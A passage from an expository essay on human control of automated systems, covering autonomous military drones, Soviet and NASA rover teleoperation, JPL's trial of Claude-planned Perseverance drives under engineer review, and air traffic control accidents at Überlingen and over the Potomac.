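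The military is also moving in this direction because it wants to fly more aircraft at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Pentagon wants to replace the Reaper with cheaper armed surveillance drones that can swarm their targets. No one could steer each drone in a swarm by hand. The Air Force also plans uncrewed aircraft to accompany its fighters. The Congressional Research Service describes a plan to order more than 100 of the first model over five years and to have an operational force by the end of the decade.

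US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. People can satisfy that rule by limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target before launch, even if they then lose contact with the weapon. They would still have made many of the decisions in advance, much as a crew does when it chooses the route an aircraft will fly if its control link fails. But they could no longer respond if a child came into view, and in Kabul such a response was the last thing that might have stopped the strike.

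## Mars rovers and control across minutes of delay

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between Earth and the Moon, so an operator on Earth waits at least 2.6 seconds to see a machine on the Moon respond. Engineers studied this problem before they had a lunar vehicle to drive. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sheridan and Ferrell asked people to grasp a small block with a remote-controlled device under delays of up to 3.2 seconds (*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, 1963). *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reported that most operators spontaneously adopted the same method of making a short movement, stopping, and waiting to see its effect before making the next one.

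This strategy, called move-and-wait, avoids the overshooting that delay causes in surgery, because the operator acts only on an up-to-date picture. The task takes longer, and Ferrell could predict how much longer from trials without delay. Each pause adds one full delay plus the operator's reaction time. A task that takes 20 seconds without delay and needs five pauses takes about 35 seconds when the delay is three seconds.

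### Driving on the Moon

The Soviet Union landed Lunokhod 1, the first rover to work on another world, in November 1970. The blog Spaceflight Histories describes two crews of five who took turns every two hours. In each crew, one man drove with a joystick, while the others navigated, operated the antenna, monitored the rover's systems and commanded the crew. The signal delay was a smaller difficulty than the rover's camera, which sent single pictures instead of continuous video. SpaceNews reports visual delays of up to 20 seconds. At 1 kilometer per hour, a vehicle covers more than 5 meters in that time, so the driver had to judge from one picture whether the next few meters were safe.

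An automatic safety system helped the crew. The 1965 agreement that commissioned the chassis already called for such a system, with its own sensors, according to the aviation site Ruaviation (2019), and the finished rover could stop itself in an emergency. Its designers planned for 90 days of operation, according to Space.com's *Lunokhod 1*, but the rover worked for more than ten months and traveled over 10 kilometers.

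Lunokhod 2 covered about 39 kilometers in 1973. Smithsonian magazine's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop* draws on a declassified report to describe how, that February, the crew spotted a crater ahead and sent the command to stop. The pictures kept shifting, which meant the rover was still moving. It stopped only after the crew had repeated the command three times. Engineers traced the fault to a scrambler in the radio system and switched to a spare. The crew had noticed the danger and made the right decision, but for a while they could not make the rover stop.

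They also disagreed with the scientists about where to go. Robinson (2014), in *Trundling Across the Moon*, quotes the geologist Alexander Basilevsky, who wanted to study hilly ground south of the landing site. The group in charge of driving cared more about a distance record and sent the rover north despite his protests. Basilevsky appealed to his superiors in Moscow, the director of the company that built the rover intervened, and the crew drove back along the rover's own tracks. People controlled Lunokhod 2 the whole time, but that did not settle whose goals it would serve.

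Joystick driving is still practical at the Moon's distance. *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* describes simulator tests from August 2023 in which operators used a display that helped them predict the vehicle's path. They completed every planned route under all the delays, but they drove more slowly, braked more often and found the work harder than without a delay.

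### Why nobody steers on Mars

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometers from Earth, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). A signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance, and about 20 minutes when the planets are far apart.

Suppose the one-way delay is 20 minutes and the rover is heading for a ditch. The first picture of the ditch takes 20 minutes to reach the driver, and an immediate order to stop takes another 20 to reach the rover. Perseverance, NASA's newest rover, has a top speed of 0.1 miles per hour, or a little over 4 centimeters per second, according to Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*. At that speed it would travel about 100 meters in 40 minutes, so if the ditch was closer than that when the picture was taken, the rover would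 be in it before the order arrived.

Move-and-wait would prevent the accident, but it would make the rover very slow. At 10 meters per step, a 100-meter drive would require ten 40-minute waits, or nearly seven hours of waiting. In its longest one-day drive, on June 19, 2025, Perseverance covered 411.7 meters in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The rovers also send most of their data through Mars orbiters, which pass overhead only a few times a day. So people on Earth normally send instructions for a whole day, or several days, at once.

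### A day of rover operations

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. A Martian day, or sol, is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations*, describe the teams that plan one, and the work usually runs in this order:

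1. Data arrive from the rover. Engineers check the condition of the wheels, arm and drill, and find out how far the last drive got.
2. Scientists choose what they want next, such as a rock to examine or a place to reach.
3. Engineers called rover planners turn these goals into commands. They study the terrain through 3D glasses, draw a route as a series of waypoints, mark areas the rover must not enter, and set limits on how far it may tilt or slip.
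4. The planners run the commands in a simulation and correct them, and the team reviews the result and approves it.
5. NASA's radio antennas send the plan to Mars. The rover carries it out alone and reports back later.

People send a Mars rover hundreds or thousands of commands for driving, the arm and the drill on nearly every sol (Martian day). They choose the goals and the route, but they cannot correct a movement while it happens.

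Collecting rock samples is like move-and-wait on a scale of days. The rover parks beside a rock and photographs it, the team picks up to four possible drilling spots, and the rover photographs those more closely before the team chooses one. Verma and colleagues say the whole sequence, which yields one scraped patch of rock and two samples, takes 12 sols. The team accepts this pace because a badly placed drill could damage the rover's only arm.

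Scientists and engineers still disagree about goals, as they did in Crimea. According to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), in March 2025 the scientists badly wanted to scrape a rock called Great Mountain, although its surface was rougher than the drilling guidelines allowed. The team went ahead, but the drill slipped and the attempt failed. Four months later the scientists proposed a rock so small that it would probably turn under the drill. After discussing the risk, the engineers concluded that this could interrupt the work but not damage the rover, and they agreed. The rock did move, but the rover had already scraped enough of it to be useful. A crew deciding on a drone strike often does not have time for such a discussion.

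### What the rover does between commands

The rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, looks up to 15 meters ahead, according to NASA. It takes pictures with two cameras, works out the height of the ground from the differences between the pictures, and ranks the possible paths toward the next waypoint, according to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020). A separate program then checks the best-ranked paths for safety, and the rover stops if none of them passes. The program estimates the lowest and highest position the ground could put each wheel in and tests the path against the worst combination, according to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021).

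Perseverance can process its images while moving. Earlier rovers had to stop to do this, which made self-driving slow, so their drivers seldom used it. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system, evaluated 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometers Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record was 2.4 kilometers evaluated by Opportunity's self-driving system over 14 years.

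"Evaluated" is an important word here, because the software sometimes maps the ground while the rover follows a path that people drew. The two papers on Perseverance's operations separate the distance by who chose the path:

| Driving mode | If an obstacle lies on the path | Share of distance to October 2022 | Share to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | The software steers around it | 75.6% | 75.3% |
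| Guarded | The rover stops | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Path sent from Earth | The rover keeps to the path | 23.4% | 23.4% |

The 88 percent figure includes 11.4 percent in which the software only made maps. According to The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*, Perseverance had driven 45.2 kilometers when it broke Opportunity's distance record in October 2026, and the project manager, Steven Lee, put the autonomous share at 90 percent. That share probably includes map-only driving too. An engineering paper quoted by IFLScience states that about 90 percent of driving up to October 2024 "used ENav to evaluate the terrain" (ENav is the current version of AutoNav). The software has chosen the path for about three-quarters of the distance.

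That is still far more than on any earlier rover, and it has let people plan more ambitiously. In spring 2022 Perseverance covered 5 kilometers in 31 sols, including 699.9 meters over three sols without anyone on Earth confirming where each day's drive began. Later that year the scientists decided to go back about a kilometer for one more sample, partly because they trusted the rover to get there quickly. This is good evidence for Shneiderman's view that automation can increase human control, since letting the software steer gave the scientists more places to choose from.

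Speed also has a disadvantage for the scientists. A rock they see in the distance on one sol may be behind the rover on the next, as a team member says in *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* (2023). Some software therefore makes scientific choices on the spot. Opportunity could detect rocks during long drives and take extra pictures of them. On Perseverance, an instrument that measures the chemistry of rocks with X-rays can collect more data where its first readings look interesting. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes this as apparently the first decision of its kind by a spacecraft on another planet. An onboard scheduler can also move tasks earlier or later within limits that engineers set. The scientists still decide in advance what counts as interesting.

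### Stopping when something goes wrong

While Perseverance drives, its software checks for dozens of faults eight times a second. At 4 centimeters per second, the rover moves about 5 millimeters between checks. It stops if it tilts too far, if its suspension bends beyond a limit or if its wheels slip too much. It then rejects driving commands until a separate command clears the fault.

Some of these stops are planned. Drivers usually set a time limit, and a drive that reaches it has gone as intended. By October 2022, Perseverance had completed 148 of 169 drives, and unexpected faults had ended 15. The other six never began because of problems unrelated to driving. A rover that stops on firm ground usually loses only a day or two, whereas a stopped surgical robot may leave a patient bleeding, and a drone has to keep flying.

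In September 2022 the rover stopped on a sand ripple that it had crossed without trouble four months earlier. The drivers had set a wheel-slip limit of 60 percent, and slip had reached 65.5 percent, which meant the rover was moving only about a third as far as its turning wheels should have carried it. The drivers studied the data and raised the limit to 90 percent for the next attempt, but a second limit, on average slip, stopped the rover again. For the third attempt they changed all the slip settings, and the rover got across. The episode took about a week.

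Slip is hard to predict because height maps show the shape of the ground but not how firmly it holds a wheel. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes keeping the existing map of obstacles and adding a trained model that estimates how easy the ground will be to cross. People also find slip hard to predict. In autumn 2024 the team judged a slope called Summerland Trail to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The slope was so loose that many drives stopped early. The rover reached the top only after the drivers tried a rockier side of the hill and drove across the slope and backwards.

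Drivers sometimes switch off a safety stop. The rover measures slip by comparing successive pictures of the ground, and late in 2024 it reached a stretch so featureless that the comparison kept failing, which ended two drives. The drivers told it to ignore these failures as long as one comparison succeeded every 20 meters. They knew from the design that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving forward, and the ground had been firm. The drone pilot near Nogales also didn't follow a safety procedure, but he was in a hurry and didn't know the state of his aircraft, while the rover's drivers had a day or more to work out what could happen.

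Over months, engineers can also change what the software may do by itself. Perseverance landed with a rule against self-driving on slopes steeper than 16 degrees. For two months in 2024, rocks and slopes made AutoNav unusable, so engineers tested looser limits in simulations and revised the software. By the end of the year, the rover was using AutoNav to attempt slopes above 20 degrees. The engineers therefore adjust the rover's freedom more slowly than the planners do, and the planners act more slowly than the software.

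### The record and its cost

Mars rovers are known for outlasting their planned missions. NASA built Spirit and Opportunity to work for 90 sols, and Opportunity lasted 14 years. NASA designed Perseverance to drive about 20 kilometers, but it has gone more than twice as far. CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world* reports that NASA has extended the rover's mission to the end of 2028. After new tests of the motors on Earth, the team hopes the rover will reach 100 kilometers.

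These lifetimes are better evidence of cautious engineering than of human control. Engineers tested the original motors to twice the planned distance, so a rover that exceeds its plan may be using a margin its builders gave it. A long-lived rover can also fall short of its original goals. The planners of Curiosity, which landed in 2012, expected it to drive 18 kilometers and analyze 11 samples within 687 sols. By sol 1237 it had analyzed 12 samples but driven less than 12.9 kilometers, according to *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018).

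A rover can be lost even when it is standing still. In 2009 the solar-powered rover Spirit drove into soft sand and never got out. Because it could not move, it could not tilt its panels toward the low winter sun, and it stopped communicating in 2010. Perseverance runs on nuclear power, so if it got stuck, it could wait much longer for people to find a way to free it, though they might not find one.

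People also send harmful commands. In 1982 the controllers of Viking 1, a lander that could not move, sent it a faulty update that disrupted the pointing of its antenna, and they never regained contact. Perseverance's team made a milder mistake when it changed some settings to protect the brakes and caused the steering motors to fault. The engineers were able to find and correct the problem because the rover had stopped and was still receiving commands, whereas the Viking 1 update cut the link its controllers needed to repair it. If an error can safely be left for a while, a delay of minutes makes little difference, but the only protection against other errors is to review commands before sending them.

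This way of working takes many people. Perseverance's robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers, although in 2022 most members also had other jobs, and separate teams look after the instruments, the science and the rover's general health. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left robotic operations between September 2024 and December 2025, for reasons including layoffs and budget cuts, and that the project replaced only 40 percent of them. NASA spent about $2.4 billion to build and launch Perseverance and expected to spend another $300 million on its first Martian year. Curiosity cost roughly $2.5 billion. Dozens of planners are affordable for a machine that expensive but would not be for a household robot.

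### Controlling the plan

People on Earth control Perseverance's drives through a plan. They choose the destination, the forbidden areas and the conditions under which it must stop. They can't change what the rover does next while it is driving, and they find out later what happened.

This gives them real control over the mission because the work is unusual in several ways. The rover moves slowly enough for its own software to stop it almost at once, and stopping is usually safe. The ground rarely changes overnight, so yesterday's pictures are still a reasonable guide, and there are no people who might walk in front of the rover. A drone crew's plan, by contrast, can become wrong when a child walks into view.

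The arrangement also avoids many of the problems that Bainbridge described. Nobody has to watch a screen for hours in case the automation fails, or take over within seconds. When Perseverance stops, its drivers have time to work out from the data what went wrong. They practice constantly because planning drives is their daily work. AutoNav took over a job that no one on Earth could have done well. This makes the rover a stronger example of high automation with human control than the da Vinci or the Reaper, though not a stronger example of safety, since its failures injure nobody.

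### Routes planned by Claude

In December 2025 JPL tested whether an AI model could do some of the planning as well. Its engineers used Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, to set the waypoints for Perseverance's drives on December 8 and 10. JPL normally spaces waypoints no more than 100 meters apart, and human planners had chosen them on every earlier mission. The main accounts come from JPL and from Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, and they differ in several respects:

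| | JPL | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude used | Orbital images and slope data, described as the same material that human planners use | Overhead images and information from years of driving, but no pictures from the ground |
| What it produced | A continuous route with waypoints | A route built from 10-meter segments, which it criticized and revised, written in the rover's command language |
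| Distance | 210 meters and 246 meters | About 400 meters in all |
| Checks | A simulated rover, with more than 500,000 variables | The same simulation and a review by JPL engineers |
| Human changes | None mentioned; a caption describes a route made without input from human route planners | Minor changes, including a more precise route between sand ripples |
| Time saved | No figure | Engineers estimate that planning time will fall by half |

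The drivers' change to Claude's planned route was small but deserves attention. Images from the ground showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers adjusted the route there. They could improve on Claude's plan because they had information it lacked. The inquiry into the Kabul strike recommended having someone challenge the team's conclusions, and a reviewer with separate evidence is even better placed to do that.

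The two drives do not show that Claude plans as well as a person. Neither account mentions another route drawn for comparison, and the rover's own software could steer around obstacles between the waypoints, so a mediocre plan might also have succeeded. The estimate of halved planning time comes from JPL's engineers but appears only in the account of the company that makes Claude, without supporting measurements. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the time spent preparing the data and checking the route. In their reports on the October 2026 distance record, CBS News and Popular Science (*NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record*) credited AutoNav and mentioned no further routes planned by Claude, so the method may not have become routine.

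The checks are the most reassuring part of the test. JPL had already studied a similar arrangement inside the rover, in which a trained model makes suggestions and a separate check has to approve them. In the 2020 paper on path planning, machine learning ranked possible paths, and the existing safety program tested each path before the rover could take it. With Claude, the approval happened on Earth and took as long as the engineers needed, which removes Bainbridge's objection that a person cannot check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them. However, a simulation can only find hazards that its model of the ground contains, and slipperiness is the hazard that both people and software have most often misjudged.

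Bainbridge's warning about lost skills applies more strongly to planning routes than to the steering that AutoNav took over, because people control the rover through its plan. Anthropic lists less time spent on training as one benefit of having Claude plan routes, but Bainbridge expected supervisors of reliable automation to need more training. An engineer who has drawn hundreds of routes may be more likely to notice at once that a corridor is too narrow than someone who has only approved Claude's.

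Longer drives will make the review harder. In February 2026 Perseverance began working out its own position by matching pictures of its surroundings to a map made from orbit, a step toward drives of a kilometer or more under a single plan. Until then, the uncertainty in its estimated position grew as it drove, and people had to correct the estimate. The new software runs on a processor with faulty memory, so it repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree.

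Endurance, a proposed NASA rover, would drive 2,000 kilometers across the Moon in about four years, at around 1 kilometer per hour, roughly ten times Perseverance's average rate. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) concludes that neither joystick driving nor supervision by computers on Earth could keep up, partly because relay satellites would not always be available. At that speed the rover would cover 100 meters, usually the maximum distance between waypoints on Mars, every six minutes. Planners could still choose its destinations and limits, but they would not have time to examine each stretch of ground before the rover crossed it.

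## Air traffic control

An air traffic controller directs more machines at once than a surgeon or a drone pilot does, but each aircraft normally has its own pilots on board. The controller gives them instructions by radio, and they do the flying. In the United States, most controllers work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also regulates aviation.

### From one controller to the next

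In the airport tower, one controller directs an airline flight along the taxiways and another, the local controller, clears it for takeoff. The tower then passes the flight to an approach facility, whose controllers use radar to manage climbing and descending traffic around one or more airports. Farther out and higher up, an en-route center takes over. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, with one controller or a small team in charge of each. A long flight crosses many sectors before another approach facility and tower guide it to landing.

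Controllers call each of these transfers a handoff. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, gives the times of an ordinary one. At 21:29:54 on July 1, 2002, a controller in Munich told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to change to Zurich's radio frequency. Seventeen seconds later the crew called Zurich, which soon gave them a four-digit code that identified the aircraft on radar.

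On the radar screen, each aircraft appears as a symbol with a label giving its call sign, altitude and speed. The controller gives the pilot short instructions, such as to turn to a heading, descend to an altitude or slow down. The pilot repeats each one back, so the controller has a chance to catch a mishearing.

Pilots can also question an instruction, refuse it by answering "unable", or break the usual rules in an emergency. In January 2025, a tower controller in Washington asked an airliner's crew whether they could land on a different runway, and the crew checked the airplane's landing performance before accepting, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The controller did not have to know how much runway the airplane needed. This division of work is a large part of why one person can direct a dozen aircraft, but a control room for driverless cars would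 not have it.

The autopilot does much of the flying, but human controllers still decide how to keep aircraft apart, and they usually give pilots instructions by voice. Air traffic control is therefore better evidence that people can stay in control of a large system than that they can stay in control of a highly automated one.

### Separation and warnings

En-route controllers normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The time this leaves to correct a mistake depends on how the aircraft are moving:

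- If one jet is following another at the same altitude and flying 60 knots faster, it needs five minutes to close a gap of 5 miles.
- If a jet leaves its assigned altitude by mistake and descends at 1,500 feet per minute, it reaches the level below in 40 seconds.
- If two jets are flying straight at each other at 480 knots each, they cover 5 miles in less than 19 seconds.

Controllers have to predict where aircraft will be in several minutes and change a course or altitude before two approaching jets are 5 miles apart. That required distance is a reserve in case a prediction is wrong.

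Two automatic systems check for conflicts that people miss. A conflict alert on the ground compares radar tracks and warns the controller. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on board aircraft warns the pilots and works independently of the controller. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second the time until each one is at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, according to the BFU, it announces "traffic, traffic" when a threatening aircraft is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

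### How many aircraft one controller can handle

The US system is designed to prevent overload before it reaches the controller. Every sector has an alert threshold, called the monitor alert parameter. Software predicts each sector's traffic minute by minute and raises an alert for any 15-minute period in which predicted traffic exceeds this threshold (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014, *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*).

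From 1995 until 2018 the FAA set the threshold from the average time that flights spent in the sector. FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) contains the table, from which these are some of the values:

| Average time in the sector | Alert threshold |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 aircraft |
| 6 minutes | 10 aircraft |
| 9 minutes | 15 aircraft |
| 11 minutes | 18 aircraft |
| 12 minutes or more | 18 aircraft |

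Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013) worked out the reasoning behind the table in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*. It assumes that each flight requires 36 seconds of handoff work and that controllers reach their limit when handoffs fill all their time. The threshold is therefore the average time flights spend in the sector, in seconds, divided by 36. If that average is six minutes, the threshold is 360 ÷ 36, or 10 aircraft. At that level, a new flight arrives every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour.

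For a sector that aircraft take 12 minutes to cross, the formula gives a threshold of 20 aircraft. The FAA capped the threshold at 18 because experience showed that safe capacity stops rising as the formula predicts when aircraft stay longer than about ten minutes. Each aircraft takes effort to watch, however long it stays. Local managers could raise or lower the threshold by up to three, and larger changes needed wider agreement.

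The rule was simple, but it treated a sector of parallel, level flights the same as one full of crossing and climbing traffic. FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced the table with a model of each sector's workload, which FAA developed with the research organization MITRE. The current rule, in FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, also lets managers change the threshold for the day's conditions, such as thunderstorms or a failed navigation aid.

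The threshold is a warning and does not stop anyone from accepting another aircraft. Traffic managers, who plan the flow but do not talk to pilots, should look one and a half to two and a half hours ahead and act about an hour before an expected overload. They can hold flights on the ground, ask for wider spacing, send traffic around the sector, or arrange for more controllers. Holding flights before takeoff is especially useful because aircraft can wait safely on the ground instead of burning fuel in the air.

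### When smaller sectors stop helping

Splitting a busy sector between two controllers helps only up to a point. Welch and colleagues divide a controller's work into four parts: handoffs, routine monitoring, resolving conflicts between aircraft, and background duties that do not depend on traffic. If the FAA cuts a sector in half across the direction of travel, each controller has half as many aircraft to monitor and half as many conflicts to resolve. But every flight still passes through both halves, so each controller handles as many handoffs per hour as the original controller did.

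Suppose a controller spends 40 percent of the time on handoffs, 10 percent on background duties and 50 percent on monitoring and conflicts. Repeated splitting would have this effect:

| Sectors | Handoffs and background, each controller | Monitoring and conflicts, each controller | Total, each controller | Total, all controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 150% |
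| 4 | 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 250% |
| 8 | 50% | 6.25% | 56.25% | 450% |

The first split relieves each controller of a quarter of the work, whereas going from four sectors to eight doubles the staff and reduces each controller's work by only about 6 percentage points. The real saving is smaller, because controllers of small sectors have to coordinate more. A jet flying at 480 knots crosses a 24-mile sector in three minutes, so a turn to avoid a storm will often take it into a neighbor's airspace, and the two controllers have to agree on the turn first. At some point these extra agreements take more time than the split saves.

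Splitting a sector lengthwise, so that different flights go to different controllers, avoids the extra handoffs but also has limits. Welch and colleagues estimate that a sector of 5,000 cubic nautical miles can handle about 120 flights an hour and one of 2,000 only about 50, mainly because conflicts take up more time in small, dense sectors. The larger sector has the volume of two and a half small ones. Even if no flight crossed more than one small sector, together they would handle about 125 flights an hour, hardly more than the undivided sector.

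These figures come from fitting a model to peak traffic counts, and the researchers warn that different mixtures of the four kinds of work fit the counts almost equally well. Their best fit gives 14 seconds for a handoff instead of 36, which suggests that the old figure included other tasks. The model is therefore more reliable for total capacity than for how controllers spend their time.

### The safety record and its causes

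Airline travel has become much safer over the past half century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. In the United States, an airliner crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, and the next crash on that scale was the Washington collision of January 2025, almost 16 years later.

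Controllers are not responsible for most of this improvement. Their main safety task is to prevent collisions, and many fatal crashes involve only one aircraft. In the crash near Buffalo, the pilots mishandled a stall, which no controller could have corrected. More reliable engines, ground-proximity warnings, and better crew training have prevented the kinds of accidents that controllers can do little about.

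The case for crediting controllers is stronger for midair collisions. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where no controller was keeping them apart, and 128 people died. The government then expanded radar control and created the agency that became the FAA. But in 1986 two aircraft collided in controlled airspace over Cerritos, a Los Angeles suburb, which led Congress to require the onboard collision-avoidance system TCAS on airliners. Collisions between airliners are now very rare, but because radar control and TCAS protect the same flights, no one can tell from the accident rate how much each contributes.

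People in aviation also learn from errors that hurt nobody. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to a confidential program run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. Airlines and the FAA have their own reporting programs, and the FAA requires air traffic facilities to report certain events.

After an accident, independent investigators publish the causes and recommend changes. In the United States, the NTSB investigates but cannot make rules, so it can criticize the FAA without having to defend its own earlier decisions. Under German law, the BFU investigates only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. In both countries, the investigations improve safety only if someone with authority acts on the findings.

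### Überlingen

In July 2002, controllers in Munich handed a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona over to controllers in Zurich. A Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was crossing the Tupolev's path at the same altitude, 36,000 feet. The planes collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing everyone on both.

The Zurich controller was responsible for only three aircraft, fewer than the lowest threshold in the old American table. But he was working alone at two workstations with different radio frequencies. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had allowed on quiet nights for years. Technicians were changing the radar system, and he didn't know that this had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen. The direct telephone lines to neighboring centers were also off, and a fault in the backup telephone kept him from calling an airport about a delayed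 Airbus. For the last five minutes he paid more attention to the Airbus than to the other two aircraft.

The BFU reconstructed the last two minutes from radar data, cockpit recordings and the aircraft's own systems:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, who then tries to telephone Zurich |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
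| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev is starting its descent, and the Boeing follows about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing reports that it is descending on TCAS advice, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

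The controllers at Karlsruhe saw the danger but had no authority over the aircraft. They tried eleven times to call the responsible controller, who had not seen the danger, and never got through. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with him first.

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. He had reason to trust the controller, who could see all the traffic and had just mentioned a conflict. But the controller did not know that TCAS had issued any instructions. Both aircraft descended because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. They would probably have avoided the collision if both crews had followed the same source.

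The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012), in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, writes that US rules already gave TCAS priority, while the international rules did not address the question. He also describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 between two airliners carrying 677 people. A trainee controller had contradicted TCAS there too, and the pilots avoided a collision only after seeing each other's aircraft. The industry therefore had a warning almost a year and a half before Überlingen.

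Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has since adopted this priority. According to the BFU's report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's design allows no procedure after an advisory other than following it.

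TCAS takes priority over the controller more for its coordination than for its intelligence. With half a minute left, the two aircraft need coordinated maneuvers, and their TCAS units can arrange these faster than three people can over the radio. The pilot still moves the controls and may refuse for safety reasons, but no longer has to choose between TCAS and the controller. Like an interlock, the rule made flying safer by leaving people less discretion in the moment, though people wrote the rule and had months to consider it.

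### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet approached Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The collision was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

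People had years to prevent the collision. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to the approach path to one runway, with no procedure to keep the two streams of traffic apart. It had not reviewed the route regularly, as its own rules required, and controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that, in a little over three years, airplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The reporting and recording systems had collected this evidence, but nobody with the power to move the route had acted on it.

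Controllers kept traffic moving with a procedure called visual separation. A pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it, and the controller can then let the two pass closer together. The procedure is legal and often sensible, but it fails if the pilot is looking at the wrong aircraft, an easy mistake at night among city lights and the landing lights of several other aircraft. Because it had worked so often, the controllers had come to depend on it as their main way to keep helicopters and airplanes apart.

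That evening, one controller was handling both the helicopters and the airplanes. The tower's procedures recommended separate controllers at certain hours but let the supervisor decide, and since June 2024 nobody had been required to record a reason for combining the jobs. Some controllers preferred the combined position because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague. The need for coordination also limits the splitting of sectors. The controller later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten aircraft 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and had thought about asking for help, but then a helicopter left. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had seven airplanes and five helicopters.

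The supervisor saw no need to separate the jobs. He had been supervising for more than two hours without a break, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert as a result. Controllers have a negotiated two-hour limit on working without a break, but it did not apply to supervisors. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people took longer to notice complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes at a simulated radar screen. This finding agrees with Bainbridge's doubts about long periods of watching.

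About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter about the jet. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller agreed. The controller meant to warn the jet too, but turned to other aircraft and never did. The NTSB found that the helicopter pilots had not positively identified the jet. They had missed part of an earlier radio message and did not know the jet was heading for a different runway.

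A conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before impact. The controller asked the helicopter whether it had the jet in sight and told it to pass behind. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for less than a second, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot again asked for visual separation, and the controller approved it. The NTSB concluded that if the controller had told either crew where the other aircraft was and ordered a turn, climb or descent, that crew could have avoided the collision. In another study the NTSB cites, experienced tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the event, so 20 seconds would often be too little.

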